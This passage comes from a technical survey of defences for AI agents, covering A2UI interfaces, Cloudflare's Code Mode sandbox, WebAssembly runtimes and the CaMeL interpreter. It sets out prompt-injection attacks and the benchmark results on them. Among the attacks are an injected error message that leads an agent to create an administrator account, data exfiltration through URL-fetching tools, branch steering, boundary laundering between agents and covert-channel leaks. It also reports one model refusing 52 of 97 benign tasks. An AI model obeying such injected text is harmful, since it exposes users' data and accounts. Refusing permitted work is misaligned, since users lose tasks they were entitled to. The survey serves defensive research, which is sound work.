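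Uddin and Hajira modelled their descriptions on formats like A2UI, but in A2UI itself some of these attacks would work only under certain conditions. A component can display only what is in its surface's data model, so it can show an internal salary only if the salary is already there. A button can delete an account only if the application offers a function for it or the agent has a tool that does it. The fake password form doesn't depend on either of these conditions.

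A2UI may even make that form more convincing, because the application draws it with the same fonts and buttons as its own login page. Google promotes this consistency as an advantage over iframes, but a panel that looks out of place at least hints to the user that the content came from somebody else. An application that accepts screens from outside agents could restore that hint by drawing a border around each surface and labeling it with the name of the agent that sent it.

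### What the designers leave to the application

A2UI's developers address these concerns mainly by giving control to the application's developers, whom they expect to replace the basic catalog with their own in most production applications. An application that never needs free-form input from an outside agent can leave out `TextField`. A2UI's documentation suggests wrapping riskier content in a custom component that enforces its own sandbox and levels of trust.

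Developers could use the same mechanism to make it harder for an agent to mislabel a button with serious consequences. For the delayed flight, a catalog might offer a `ConfirmRebooking` component that fixes the button's wording and takes the price from the airline's booking system. The agent would supply only a flight number, so there would be much less for it to misdescribe. But developers would have to build a component for every important action, and the most sensitive part of the screen would again be a fixed widget.

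Custom components can also widen the interface. If a developer wraps an existing file browser and adds it to the catalog, the agent can use whatever the file browser exposes through its properties and events. The renderer checks that each request has the right format, but passing that check is little evidence that the file browser is safe to offer.

Standard tests of generated interfaces may not reveal deception. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), one agent looked up data, a second wrote a form as React code, and a simulated user filled it in by controlling a browser. The simulated user could act only through the form, because it could not call the task's tools or edit the database. The first agent then acted on the answers, and an evaluator checked the final state of the database. This is a good way to test whether a form works, but the test gave the simulated user a complete statement of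 its goal at the start and did not ask it to judge whether the form was trustworthy.

Having another agent inspect each screen would not safely replace a person's judgement either. *Don't Click That* (2026) cites work by Cuvin and colleagues in which deceptive interfaces misled people 31% of the time and agents 70% of the time. It also cites Ersoy and colleagues, who found that a single manipulative design element diverted agents from their task in 41% of cases, and that stronger agents were more susceptible. However, those agents were using websites, not reviewing A2UI messages, and a reviewer that reads the JSON can at least see which action a button triggers.

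## Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which programs can call only the functions supplied

Code Mode lets the model write any JavaScript program, whereas an A2UI agent can't add two numbers inside the screen it describes, because the format has no function for addition. The model's program runs in a sandbox and can reach the outside world only through functions the developer has supplied. Varda and Pai introduced the design in September 2025. The sandbox that Code Mode uses became available to all paying customers of Cloudflare's Workers platform on 24 March 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta* (2026).

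### From a list of tools to a program

When an agent connects to an MCP server, Cloudflare's software fetches the server's list of tools and converts it into an interface in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that describes what kind of value each function takes and returns. The tools' documentation becomes comments. For a server that offers weather reports and email, the result might look like this:

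```ts
declare const codemode: {
  /** Current weather for a place. Temperatures are in Fahrenheit. */
  get_current_weather: (input: { location: string }) =>
    Promise<{ temperature: number; conditions: string }>;
  /** Sends an email. */
  send_email: (input: { to: string; subject: string; body: string }) =>
    Promise<{ sent: boolean }>;
};
```

The model reads this interface in its context, but it has only one tool, which runs a program. Cloudflare's *Codemode*, the documentation for the current library, includes a program that looks up the weather in London and emails a team if it is sunny. A longer program of the same kind could check three cities for dangerous heat:

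```js
async () => {
  const hot = [];
  for (const city of ["Austin", "Boston", "Denver"]) {
    const weather = await codemode.get_current_weather({ location: city });
    if (weather.temperature > 90) hot.push(city);
  }
  if (hot.length > 0) {
    await codemode.send_email({
      to: "crew@example.com",
      subject: "Heat warning",
      body: hot.join(", ")
    });
  }
  return hot;
}
```

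The types help the model write a correct program. JavaScript doesn't enforce them when the program runs, so the software outside the sandbox still has to check the arguments it receives.

### One call from the isolate to the host

The library first parses the program and fixes common formatting mistakes. It then creates a new **isolate**, an instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Each isolate has its own memory. It starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes, so Cloudflare can create one for every program and discard it afterwards. The usual JavaScript functions for opening network connections produce errors inside the isolate.

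The program's first call is for the weather in Austin. The isolate contains no weather code. The `codemode` object is a stand-in that sends the function's name and arguments out of the sandbox through a **binding**, a live object that connects the sandbox to specific code outside it. The host, which is the agent software that started the isolate, looks up the function and calls the right MCP server. If the server requires an access token, the host adds it to the request. The answer returns by the same route, and the program stores it in the variable `weather`.

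The host is therefore the mediator. After the program finishes, the host passes the model the list of hot cities and anything the program logged. The model never receives the three weather reports, and neither the model nor the program receives the token.

Varda and Pai conclude from this that the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". That is true of keys that stay with the host. But tool results enter the sandbox, and Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns developers not to expose credentials through them. For example, a function that creates an access token normally has to return it, and a function that reads files may return a file containing a password. The program can then pass the secret to any other function it can call. A hijacked agent can also misuse the access a key provides without seeing the key.

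### What a program can do between calls

In an ordinary tool call, the model writes out the arguments itself, whereas a program can calculate the arguments of a later call from the results of earlier ones. In the heat example, the text of the email doesn't exist until the loop has finished. The program can produce the same effects as ordinary tool calls and no others, but it can process far more data before the model runs out of context or miscopies something.

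Anthropic's post *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript goes through the model twice, once as the result of the first call and once as an argument to the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. A program can copy the transcript without passing it through the model, or filter a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows so that only five reach the model.

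Anthropic's version presents each tool as a file in a folder. The model lists the folders and reads only the files it needs, which in Anthropic's example reduces the tokens from 150,000 to 2,000. The harness can also replace names and email addresses with placeholders before the model sees them and restore the real values when the program passes them to another tool. Agents can save intermediate results and working functions as files and reuse them. This makes long tasks easier but lets private data carry over between sessions. Cloudflare's isolates keep nothing by default, though *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* (Varda, Pai and Gupta) describes an optional file store that persists between programs.

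Commenting on Anthropic's November post, Willison (2025) wrote that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs worked better for him. These programs also let an agent combine steps, but they require a shell, which gives the agent much more access than an isolate does.

Programs also weaken the limit that many harnesses place on the number of steps an agent can take. Cloudflare's sample agent stops after ten steps, but a single step can contain a loop that sends a hundred emails. Cloudflare's executor has a time limit, 30 seconds by default, but its documented options don't include a limit on the number of calls. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) describes a similar system that limits both time and the number of calls.

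The model also can't see each result before deciding what to do next, so it has to write a branch for each possible result in advance. This is easy when the program only has to check whether a temperature is above 90, but much harder when the branch depends on a judgement, such as whether a customer's reply sounds angry.

### Tests by people outside Cloudflare

Varda and colleagues at Cloudflare report that converting an MCP server to TypeScript can cut token use by 81%. Researchers outside the company have found similar savings, but less consistent improvements in success.

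Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared agents that wrote programs with agents that used ordinary tool calling, on 34 tasks using ten real MCP servers. The agents that wrote programs used far fewer tokens and often finished in one turn, while ordinary tool calling could take dozens. Both kinds of agent scored about the same in most settings. The agents that wrote programs did worse on some tasks involving three servers, usually because the program left out a branch, whereas an agent working step by step could sometimes notice the problem and recover. The study tested GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1, which are now old, and used other copies of GPT-4o to score the results.

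*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three smaller open-weight models on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. A program checked the company's state after each task. Rai ran the code-writing version with and without short descriptions of what each function returns, and registered his main predictions before the final tests.

| Model | Ordinary tool calls | Programs, with return descriptions | Programs, without them | Tokens per task, ordinary calls | Tokens per task, programs with descriptions |
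|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Qwen and Nemotron clearly did better with programs than with ordinary calls. Gemma's gain of 2.5 percentage points was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the return descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with programs, probably because the model has to write code that uses a result before it has seen one. This matters for Code Mode because the interface in Cloudflare's launch post describes every function's result as an object that may contain anything.

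Rai used simulated tools that answered instantly, wrote their return descriptions himself, and didn't use Cloudflare's sandbox. His results therefore support calling tools from code in general more than they support Cloudflare's product. In a broader comparison, *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) found that code matched or beat ordinary tool calls for 11 of 14 models.

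### Cloudflare's whole API behind two functions

Loading an interface into the model's context stops working when the interface is very large. Cloudflare's API, which customers' software uses to manage their websites and networks, has more than 2,500 endpoints, each a separate operation. In a later company post, Carey introduces an MCP server that covers all of them with two tools, `search` and `execute`.

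Suppose a user asks the agent to protect a website from a flood of hostile traffic. The model writes a program for `search` that filters the API's full description by keyword. The description stays in the sandbox, and the model gets back a list of ten relevant endpoints. A second search finds the permitted settings for one of them. The model then writes two programs for `execute`, which supplies a function called `cloudflare.request`. The first lists the site's existing protection rules, and the second fetches the details. The sequence takes four tool calls.

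According to Carey, describing the two tools takes about 1,000 tokens, whereas describing every endpoint as a separate tool would take 1.17 million. That is a reduction of 99.9%, but a server with all those tools would be impractical because their descriptions would not fit in the context of the leading models. Cloudflare's previous approach was to offer a separate server for each product. The 99.9% figure also leaves out the tokens the model uses to write searches and read their results.

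Dunkel makes this distinction clear when reporting a similar saving, from about 142,000 tokens to about 1,000 for 1,833 tools. His tool descriptions take about 77 tokens each, and Cloudflare's would take about 470, so the saving depends heavily on the length of the descriptions being replaced.

The server's two tools can reach the whole API, because `cloudflare.request` accepts any method and path in it. The access token limits what an agent can do. When users connect, they choose which permissions to grant, and the server restricts the token to those. An agent with permission only to read settings can't change them, however it writes its program. Carey presents it as an advantage that the same two tools will reach new products without new definitions. But this also means nobody has to review a new tool before agents can use a new product, so a broad permission may come to cover more than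 the user had in mind.

### Supplied objects and filtered traffic

A more common way to connect a sandboxed program to a service is to give it network access and filter its traffic. Varda and Pai argue that this is difficult because the filter may not be able to distinguish the requests a task legitimately needs from others, and the model has to guess which requests the filter will block. With a binding, the permitted actions are the object's functions. The model can read the list of functions, and the developer doesn't have to write rules for anything else.

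Varda and colleagues illustrate this with a chat room. Their interface has functions to read recent messages, subscribe to new ones and post a message. It has no function to delete a message or invite a member, so those actions don't need to be blocked. A filter that enforced the same limits on web traffic would have to interpret every request the chat service accepts, including any header or parameter that changes the request's meaning.

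Dunkel gives two examples of how easily such a filter could go wrong. Web requests normally use the GET method to read data and POST to submit it. A filter that allowed GET and blocked POST would block `POST /search`, which only reads data, and allow `GET /admin/reset-cache`, which clears stored data.

A binding is a capability in Miller and colleagues' sense, and the program has no ambient authority over the network. This is a good reason to prefer supplied objects, regardless of Cloudflare's performance figures.

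However, the advantage depends on someone writing a narrow object. Cloudflare's server for its own API doesn't provide one, because `cloudflare.request` works much like a general web connection to one service. To enforce a finer rule than the token's permissions allow, such as letting the agent edit only one kind of firewall rule, a developer would have to inspect the method, path and contents of each request, which brings the filtering problem back inside the binding. Cloudflare also supports filtering web requests directly, since an agent may need an existing software library that expects ordinary web access.

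### A function that fetches any web address

Varda and Pai describe the sandbox as "totally isolated from the Internet", with MCP servers as its only access to the outside. Their example connects an agent to a GitHub software project's MCP server, which supplies four functions. Three fetch or search the project's documentation and code. The fourth, `fetch_generic_url_content`, fetches the content of any web address, so a program in the sandbox can still read web pages through the server.

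The isolate still has no network connection. When the program calls the fourth function, the request goes through the binding to the host, then to the MCP server, which contacts the website. As with picture addresses in A2UI, the web address can carry private data to whoever runs the website. The website can also return text with hidden instructions. If the forbidden effects *F* include sending private data to an outsider, this interface fails the containment test.

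According to its description, the function respects robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages automated programs may visit. This protects websites from unwanted visitors, but it doesn't keep the agent away from an attacker's site, because the attacker can allow every page. The description also includes an instruction to use the function for addresses found in the documentation, but the model may not follow it, and the published interface accepts any text as an address.

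The damage this could do depends on what else is in the sandbox. With this server alone, the three other functions return material about one open-source project, but the program could still leak something from the conversation, because the model can write anything in its context into the program. The danger is greater if the developer also connects a server for email or company files. The functions then match the "read, send" row of the office example in the first section, even though the function that sends the data has a name that suggests it reads data.

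The developer could leave out the fourth function, or wrap it so that it accepts only addresses on an allowlist. The host could also enforce the suggestion by recording the addresses that appeared in the documentation and refusing all others. An attacker who could edit the documentation might still learn something from which listed addresses the agent visited, but much less than from an address the program could compose freely.

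### Checking permissions inside a running program

When an agent makes ordinary tool calls, the application can show each one to the user and ask for approval. In Code Mode, the application receives a single request to run a program. Before approving the heat program, a user would have to read its code to learn that it may send an email, and a longer program could calculate the recipient while it runs.

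Dunkel, who built a system of this kind, says that checks have to move from the MCP request to each function call inside the program. His system labels each function as read, write, admin or dangerous, and compares the label with the user's role every time a program calls the function. If a program described as read-only calls a dangerous function, the system still uses the function's label to check that call. It logs the result of every check.

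Cloudflare's guide to server patterns similarly says that running code in a sandbox does not replace authorization, and that developers should check permissions and obtain approvals in the host's functions before anything takes effect. The library can't pause a program to ask the user for approval. It withholds from programs any tool the developer has marked as needing approval, and the agent has to request that tool through an ordinary call. This is a safe default, but it only works if the developer remembers to mark the tool.

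A refusal halfway through a program can also leave a task partly done. If a program creates an invoice and the host then refuses to let it send the email, the invoice remains. The model has to find out what happened and clean up, or the developer has to supply a single function that either creates the invoice and sends the email or does neither.

Felendler and colleagues show why isolation can't replace these checks. In one of their attacks, a database tool returned an error message containing instructions. In response, the agent rewrote its program, and the new program created an administrator account before answering the user's question. It did this without leaving its sandbox, by calling functions that the developer had supplied.

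They report that this attack works only on agents that write code, because error messages in ordinary MCP serve as feedback. Their reasoning isn't entirely convincing, since an ordinary agent also reads its error messages and chooses another call. In a small pilot by Rai, injected instructions succeeded in 14.8% of runs with ordinary calls and 9.3% of runs with programs, but the difference could be due to chance. It remains unclear whether writing code makes an agent easier to hijack.

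### Isolates and WebAssembly runtimes

Other systems supply specific resources without using JavaScript. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from Rust, C and other languages. A WebAssembly program can calculate within its own memory, but it has no built-in way to open a file or contact a server, so the runtime that loads it must supply every outside function. Wasmtime, one such runtime, can let a program open files in a particular directory but nowhere else.

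A coding agent could do all its work by writing Rust programs, compiling them to WebAssembly and asking the harness to run each one with access to only one project directory. The harness would log the directory, so anyone reading the log later could tell which files the program might have changed. They couldn't tell this from a log of shell commands, because a command can start other programs and touch any file the user owns. For Code Mode, the equivalent record is a list of the calls that reached the host.

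The directory works like a binding, but it offers only general file operations. A binding can be more specific, for example by letting a program add a line to a report without reading the rest. Developers can write such functions for WebAssembly too, so the difference comes mostly from their habits.

| | V8 isolate with bindings | WebAssembly runtime with granted resources |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent usually writes | JavaScript | Rust or another compiled language |
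| What the program receives | Objects with functions | Functions and directories |
| Limit on running time | A clock, 30 seconds by default in Cloudflare's library | A clock, or a maximum number of instructions |
| What the isolation relies on | V8, Cloudflare's extra defences and the host's functions | The runtime's compiler and the functions it supplies |

Unlike a time limit, an instruction limit stops a runaway program at the same point no matter how busy the machine is. Neither limit can undo an email the program has already sent.

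Both designs rely on software to keep each program inside its own memory. V8, a large engine built to run JavaScript quickly, is far from Anderson's ideal of a monitor small enough to test completely. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Cloudflare adds a second sandbox around its isolates, uses hardware features to protect memory and installs V8 security fixes within hours.

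Cloudflare has also worked on defences against Spectre, a family of attacks in which one program infers another's data from timing differences in the processor. Spectre is a modern form of Lampson's covert channel. It matters here because an isolate often runs on the same machine, and sometimes on the same thread, as the software that created it.

A runtime that handles only WebAssembly probably has fewer places for such bugs, because the language is simpler. But it still translates untrusted code into machine instructions, and a mistake in the translation could let a program read outside its own memory. The functions it supplies must also check file paths correctly. Choosing WebAssembly doesn't necessarily avoid V8, because V8 can also run it, and Cloudflare's isolates support it.

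Compiling the program is a separate risk. In some languages, source code can include other files or run its own code during compilation. If the compiler runs with the user's full access, the agent's source code could reach files that the finished program cannot open, so the harness has to sandbox the compiler too.

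## CaMeL, an interpreter that tracks where data came from

Code Mode's host can check each function call that a program makes, but two calls that each pass the check can still leak a secret together. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to start a software project by copying a configuration file from an older project, and then to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, a password that programs use to access a service. One tool copies the file, another runs the Git commands that publish the project, and the key is published with it. Adam and colleagues observed this leak with Claude 4.5 Haiku, with no attacker involved.

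The user wants both functions, so neither can be removed, as with the office assistant that could read salaries and send messages. A fixed rule could prevent the leak only if it were very broad, such as one that cuts off the network, and Adam and colleagues expect users to disable such a rule quickly. The mediator needs information about what is in the data it is about to send.

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is an attempt to give the mediator this information. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), mainly as a defence against prompt injection.

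### Two models and an interpreter

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) traces the design to a pattern Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, so it can have the harness display `$email-summary-1` without reading the summary.

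Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in this pattern. The quarantined model can't call tools, but its answers become tool arguments. If it looks up Bob's email address in some notes, anyone who can edit the notes can choose where an email meant for Bob goes.

CaMeL adds an interpreter that tracks where data came from. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. The interpreter parses the program into a tree, evaluates it piece by piece and attaches a label to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the label records the value's *sources* (where it came from) and its *readers* (the people who may read it). CaMeL calls this label a capability, although it doesn't grant access to anything, unlike the capabilities in Hardy's remedy for the compiler.

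A value computed from two others comes from the sources of both, and only people who may read both may read it. If the program computes *c* from *a* and *b*, then

*sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)*

*readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)*

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a **policy**, a Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. It returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

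Code Mode also runs a program outside the model, but it returns the program's output to the model, which can then write another program. CaMeL's privileged model receives almost no information from the data. If its program fails, it receives an error message, which the software censors to remove untrusted text.

### A document for Bob and a changed address

In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, which Willison reproduces, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write this program:

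```python
notes = find_meeting_notes("Bob")
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find Bob's email address", notes, output_schema=EmailStr)
name = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the name of the document Bob asked for", notes, output_schema=str)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="The document you asked for",
           attachment=document)
```

Suppose that the user, Bob and Carol all attended the meeting and can all edit the notes, and that the company's file store shares the document with only the user and Bob. The values then have these labels:

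| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Meeting notes | User, Bob, Carol |
| `address` and `name` | Meeting notes, quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol |
| `document` | File store, meeting notes, quarantined model | User, Bob |
| The email's subject | The program itself | Anyone |

A reasonable policy for `send_email` allows the call if the user supplied the address or if the recipient already has permission to read everything in the message. In an ordinary run, the address comes from the notes, so the call must meet the second condition. Bob has permission to read the document, so the email goes out.

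Suppose an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes. The privileged model writes the same program, because it never sees the notes. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address, which passes the format check because it is a valid email address. The interpreter fetches the document and reaches `send_email`. The user didn't supply the attacker's address, and its owner isn't among the document's readers, so the interpreter refuses the call. Willison describes a variant in which the system asks the user to approve any unknown address.

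The attacker could change the document's name instead. If the new name belongs to a salary file that Bob isn't allowed to read, the policy blocks the call again. But if it belongs to a different document that Bob is allowed to read, the policy allows the call and Bob gets the wrong file. The policy can't catch this because the label on `name` records where the name came from, not whether it is correct.

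Labels could also prevent the API key leak, but only if they stayed with the key when it was copied. CaMeL's interpreter labels the values that pass through its program. A tool that copies a file directly on the disk never returns the key to the program, so the developer would have to make the tool store a label with the new file.

Adam and colleagues focus on what happens inside the tools. Their software analyses a tool's code to find every way it can affect files or the network. It then checks that the developer has wrapped each one in a small sandbox that accepts a separate policy for every call. In one of their examples, a tool for writing files also reports each file's size to a metrics service, which its description doesn't mention. CaMeL's interpreter couldn't detect this, because the report is not a call in the program it runs.

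### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define what CaMeL guarantees. It provides **control-flow integrity**, which means that the agent's tool calls always follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. It also applies a chosen set of policies to every call. In the first section's notation, CaMeL narrows *R(I)*, the set of effects the agent can reach, to the effects of that one program, and the policies remove some of those.

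This holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model's answers, because the design doesn't rely on recognizing attacks. It assumes that the user's request is honest and that the interpreter and policies are correct.

Untrusted data can still decide which branch of the program runs. If the program pays an invoice whenever an email describes it as approved, an attacker can trigger the payment by sending such an email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

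A program can also have so many branches that control-flow integrity gives very little protection. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched off on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose any tool to call.

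The policies check only what the people who wrote them thought to check. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent requests for approval may lead users to approve everything. Asking the user about Bob's address doesn't protect the document if the user approves without reading the question.

Policies cover only tool calls, not the text that the agent shows its user. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) imagine a PDF that tells the reader to forward the file to an outside address. The agent can't act on this instruction, but it may repeat it in a summary, and the user may then forward the file.

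### Leaks that the labels miss

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the way CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels. If a program sends an email only when a secret bank balance is high, the email reveals something about the balance. CaMeL correctly refuses to send the email inside that branch. But a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so a variable that the other branch would have changed can keep its public label even though its value now depends on the secret. They also found that an untrusted value could count as trusted after being inserted into a piece of text.

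Secrets can also leak through the code that retries failed programs. This is ordinary Python running outside the interpreter, and it doesn't carry any labels over to the new attempt. Whether a policy blocked the previous attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. An attacker can't directly tell the privileged model to write a program that does this, because the model never reads the attacker's text. But the model could write one by accident, and the labels wouldn't reliably catch the leak.

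Tallam and Miller also consider covert channels of the kind Lampson described. A loop can reveal a number by how many times it contacts a website, an error can reveal whether a condition was true, and the running time can reveal either. They propose limiting loops that depend on secrets, returning errors as ordinary values and making sensitive operations always take the same time.

### AgentDojo

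Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tools. Its 97 ordinary tasks fall into four groups: 40 in an email, calendar and file workspace, 21 in the chat program Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. The benchmark also has 35 attacker goals, such as sending someone a link. Each attack plants instructions for one of these goals in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. Pairing every task with every attack in the same group gives 949 cases. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without attacks, and how often the attacker succeeds.

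Published success rates for CaMeL vary. Tallam and Miller quote a figure of 67% of tasks completed, without naming the model. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, quote the developers' results for CaMeL with GPT-4o, which completed 53.6% of tasks when there were no attacks and let no attacks succeed. In their own runs, GPT-4o with no defence completed 83.0% of tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded.

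In later studies, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026, *CapLite*) ran CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small, and Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with two stronger models, with and without policies. In the table, the baseline for the banking tasks is CaMeL with its policies off.

| Test | Tasks solved in the comparison | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
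| Xu and colleagues, average of 15 models, no defence as comparison | 59.4% | 24.9% | 20 of 13,935 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking only | 66.7% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 completed runs |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, banking only | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0 of 357 completed runs |

In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in a smaller set and solved 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Across the studies, CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, but the agent completes far fewer tasks.

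Much of this security comes from writing the program first. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking cases, the attack needed a call that an ordinary program for the task would not contain. In the other 47, such a program could have carried out the attack. With policies off, five of 622 completed runs ended in a successful attack. Turning the policies on stopped all attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The policies don't seem worthwhile on this benchmark, but its standard attacks mostly try to give the agent a new task, and a policy matters most against an attacker who changes an address or an amount.

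CaMeL also uses many tokens. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 93,700 per run, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. Many of their models had trouble writing valid programs, and CaMeL allows up to ten rounds of repairs. One model had no working program in 68% of its runs. A stronger model would probably use fewer tokens on repairs. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences that use prompts or filters, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

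Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak to show how good a defence is. They tested a much simpler defence than CaMeL, in which a second model removes suspicious instructions from tool results before the agent reads them. It also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks, more than with CaMeL. But this defence works only as long as the second model recognizes each attack. Willison objects to such defences because an attacker can keep searching for the 1% of attacks that get through. A perfect score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence for either design, and the main argument for CaMeL is its guarantee.

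### Proposals for a stricter or faster CaMeL

In July 2025, Tallam and Miller of the security company SentinelAI proposed several changes to CaMeL. Their version would screen the user's request for suspicious links and phrases, and scan the agent's answers for hidden instructions. This could help with the misleading PDF, but both checks work only if they recognize the attack, so neither extends CaMeL's guarantee.

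They would also adjust the policies to the risk. Reading public data would need only a basic check, moving a file within the user's workspace might need a quick confirmation, and sending email or money would need full checks and stronger approval. This should reduce interruptions, but reading can also leak data, as with Code Mode's function for fetching web pages.

To save time, Tallam and Miller suggest reusing programs for common requests, reading structured data with ordinary code, and giving the quarantined model many items at once. They report that the first two measures cut tokens and delay by up to half in internal tests. They didn't report AgentDojo results with these changes, so the effect on how many tasks the agent completes is unknown.

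Their most ambitious proposal was a small programming language with a proof that secrets can't affect public results except through approved channels. Garby and colleagues built such a language, with a machine-checked proof that its interpreter satisfies **noninterference**. This means that changing data an observer shouldn't see can't change the probabilities of what the observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

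An agent written in this language tests its program on a simulated version of the tools until it works, and only then runs it on real data. Errors caused by real data therefore never reach the model that writes the program. That model can also approve specific uses of untrusted data in advance. For example, if the user asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on a website and send $50, the payment has to depend on data from the website.

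With GPT-5.2, this agent solved 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate with policies on. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the agent applies only some of CaMeL's policies. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as directed in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Labels can't prevent this attack, because the task is to follow the file's instructions.

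Nikolaou and colleagues instead check CaMeL's program before it runs. Their software converts the program into a map of its possible steps and searches the map for violations of rules such as

*AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))*

*AG* means "at every step of every possible run", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. If the search finds a violation, the model receives a description of the path that breaks the rule and can repair the program before any tool runs. Rules can also cover a whole run, for example by requiring the agent to resolve or escalate every security incident it opens. CaMeL's own policies can't easily express such rules, because each policy checks a single call. The map simplifies loops, so the software may reject some safe programs.

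For small models that can't write reliable programs, Xu and colleagues drop the program. Their agent fixes its list of actions before reading any data. Ordinary code then blocks an action unless the user's request states every recipient, amount, object or destination. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the average run used only 17,100 tokens. The agent solved 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL. However, it would have to ask about Bob's address every time, because the address is in the notes, not the request.

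### Several CaMeL agents working together

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL's guarantee still holds when one agent delegates work to others. In their example, an orchestrator asks a database agent for information about job applicants, summarizes it and asks a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. All three agents run CaMeL. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

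The database agent and the orchestrator treat the planted text as data, and their programs don't change. But the orchestrator puts the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats that message as a request from its user. The notification agent's privileged model reads the planted instruction and writes a program with an extra call that emails the details to the attacker. Untrusted data has become a trusted request just by passing from one agent to another, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of such agents with at least one untrusted source is vulnerable to this if its agents can pass along what they read.

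Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the summary has to be sent as a variable. The receiving agent's privileged model can write a program that uses the variable, but the model can't read its contents. Each variable keeps its labels, so the receiving agent's policies can still check those labels.

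Multi-CaMeL was tested on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among specialized agents. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so its results can't show whether the defences reduce attacks. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each model completed.

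| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

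Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional drop in completed tasks with multi-CaMeL as modest. It averaged 3.2 percentage points on a second benchmark, which covers industrial equipment maintenance, but almost nine points in the table above. Stronger models generally lost less. All these tests ran without policies, so they measure only the protection gained by fixing the program in advance. An attacker could still have changed a recipient's address, and adding policies would probably reduce the number of completed tasks further.

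### Writing the program before seeing the data

Most of the failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests occurred because the model had to write the whole program before any tool returned a result. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already has a branch for that case.

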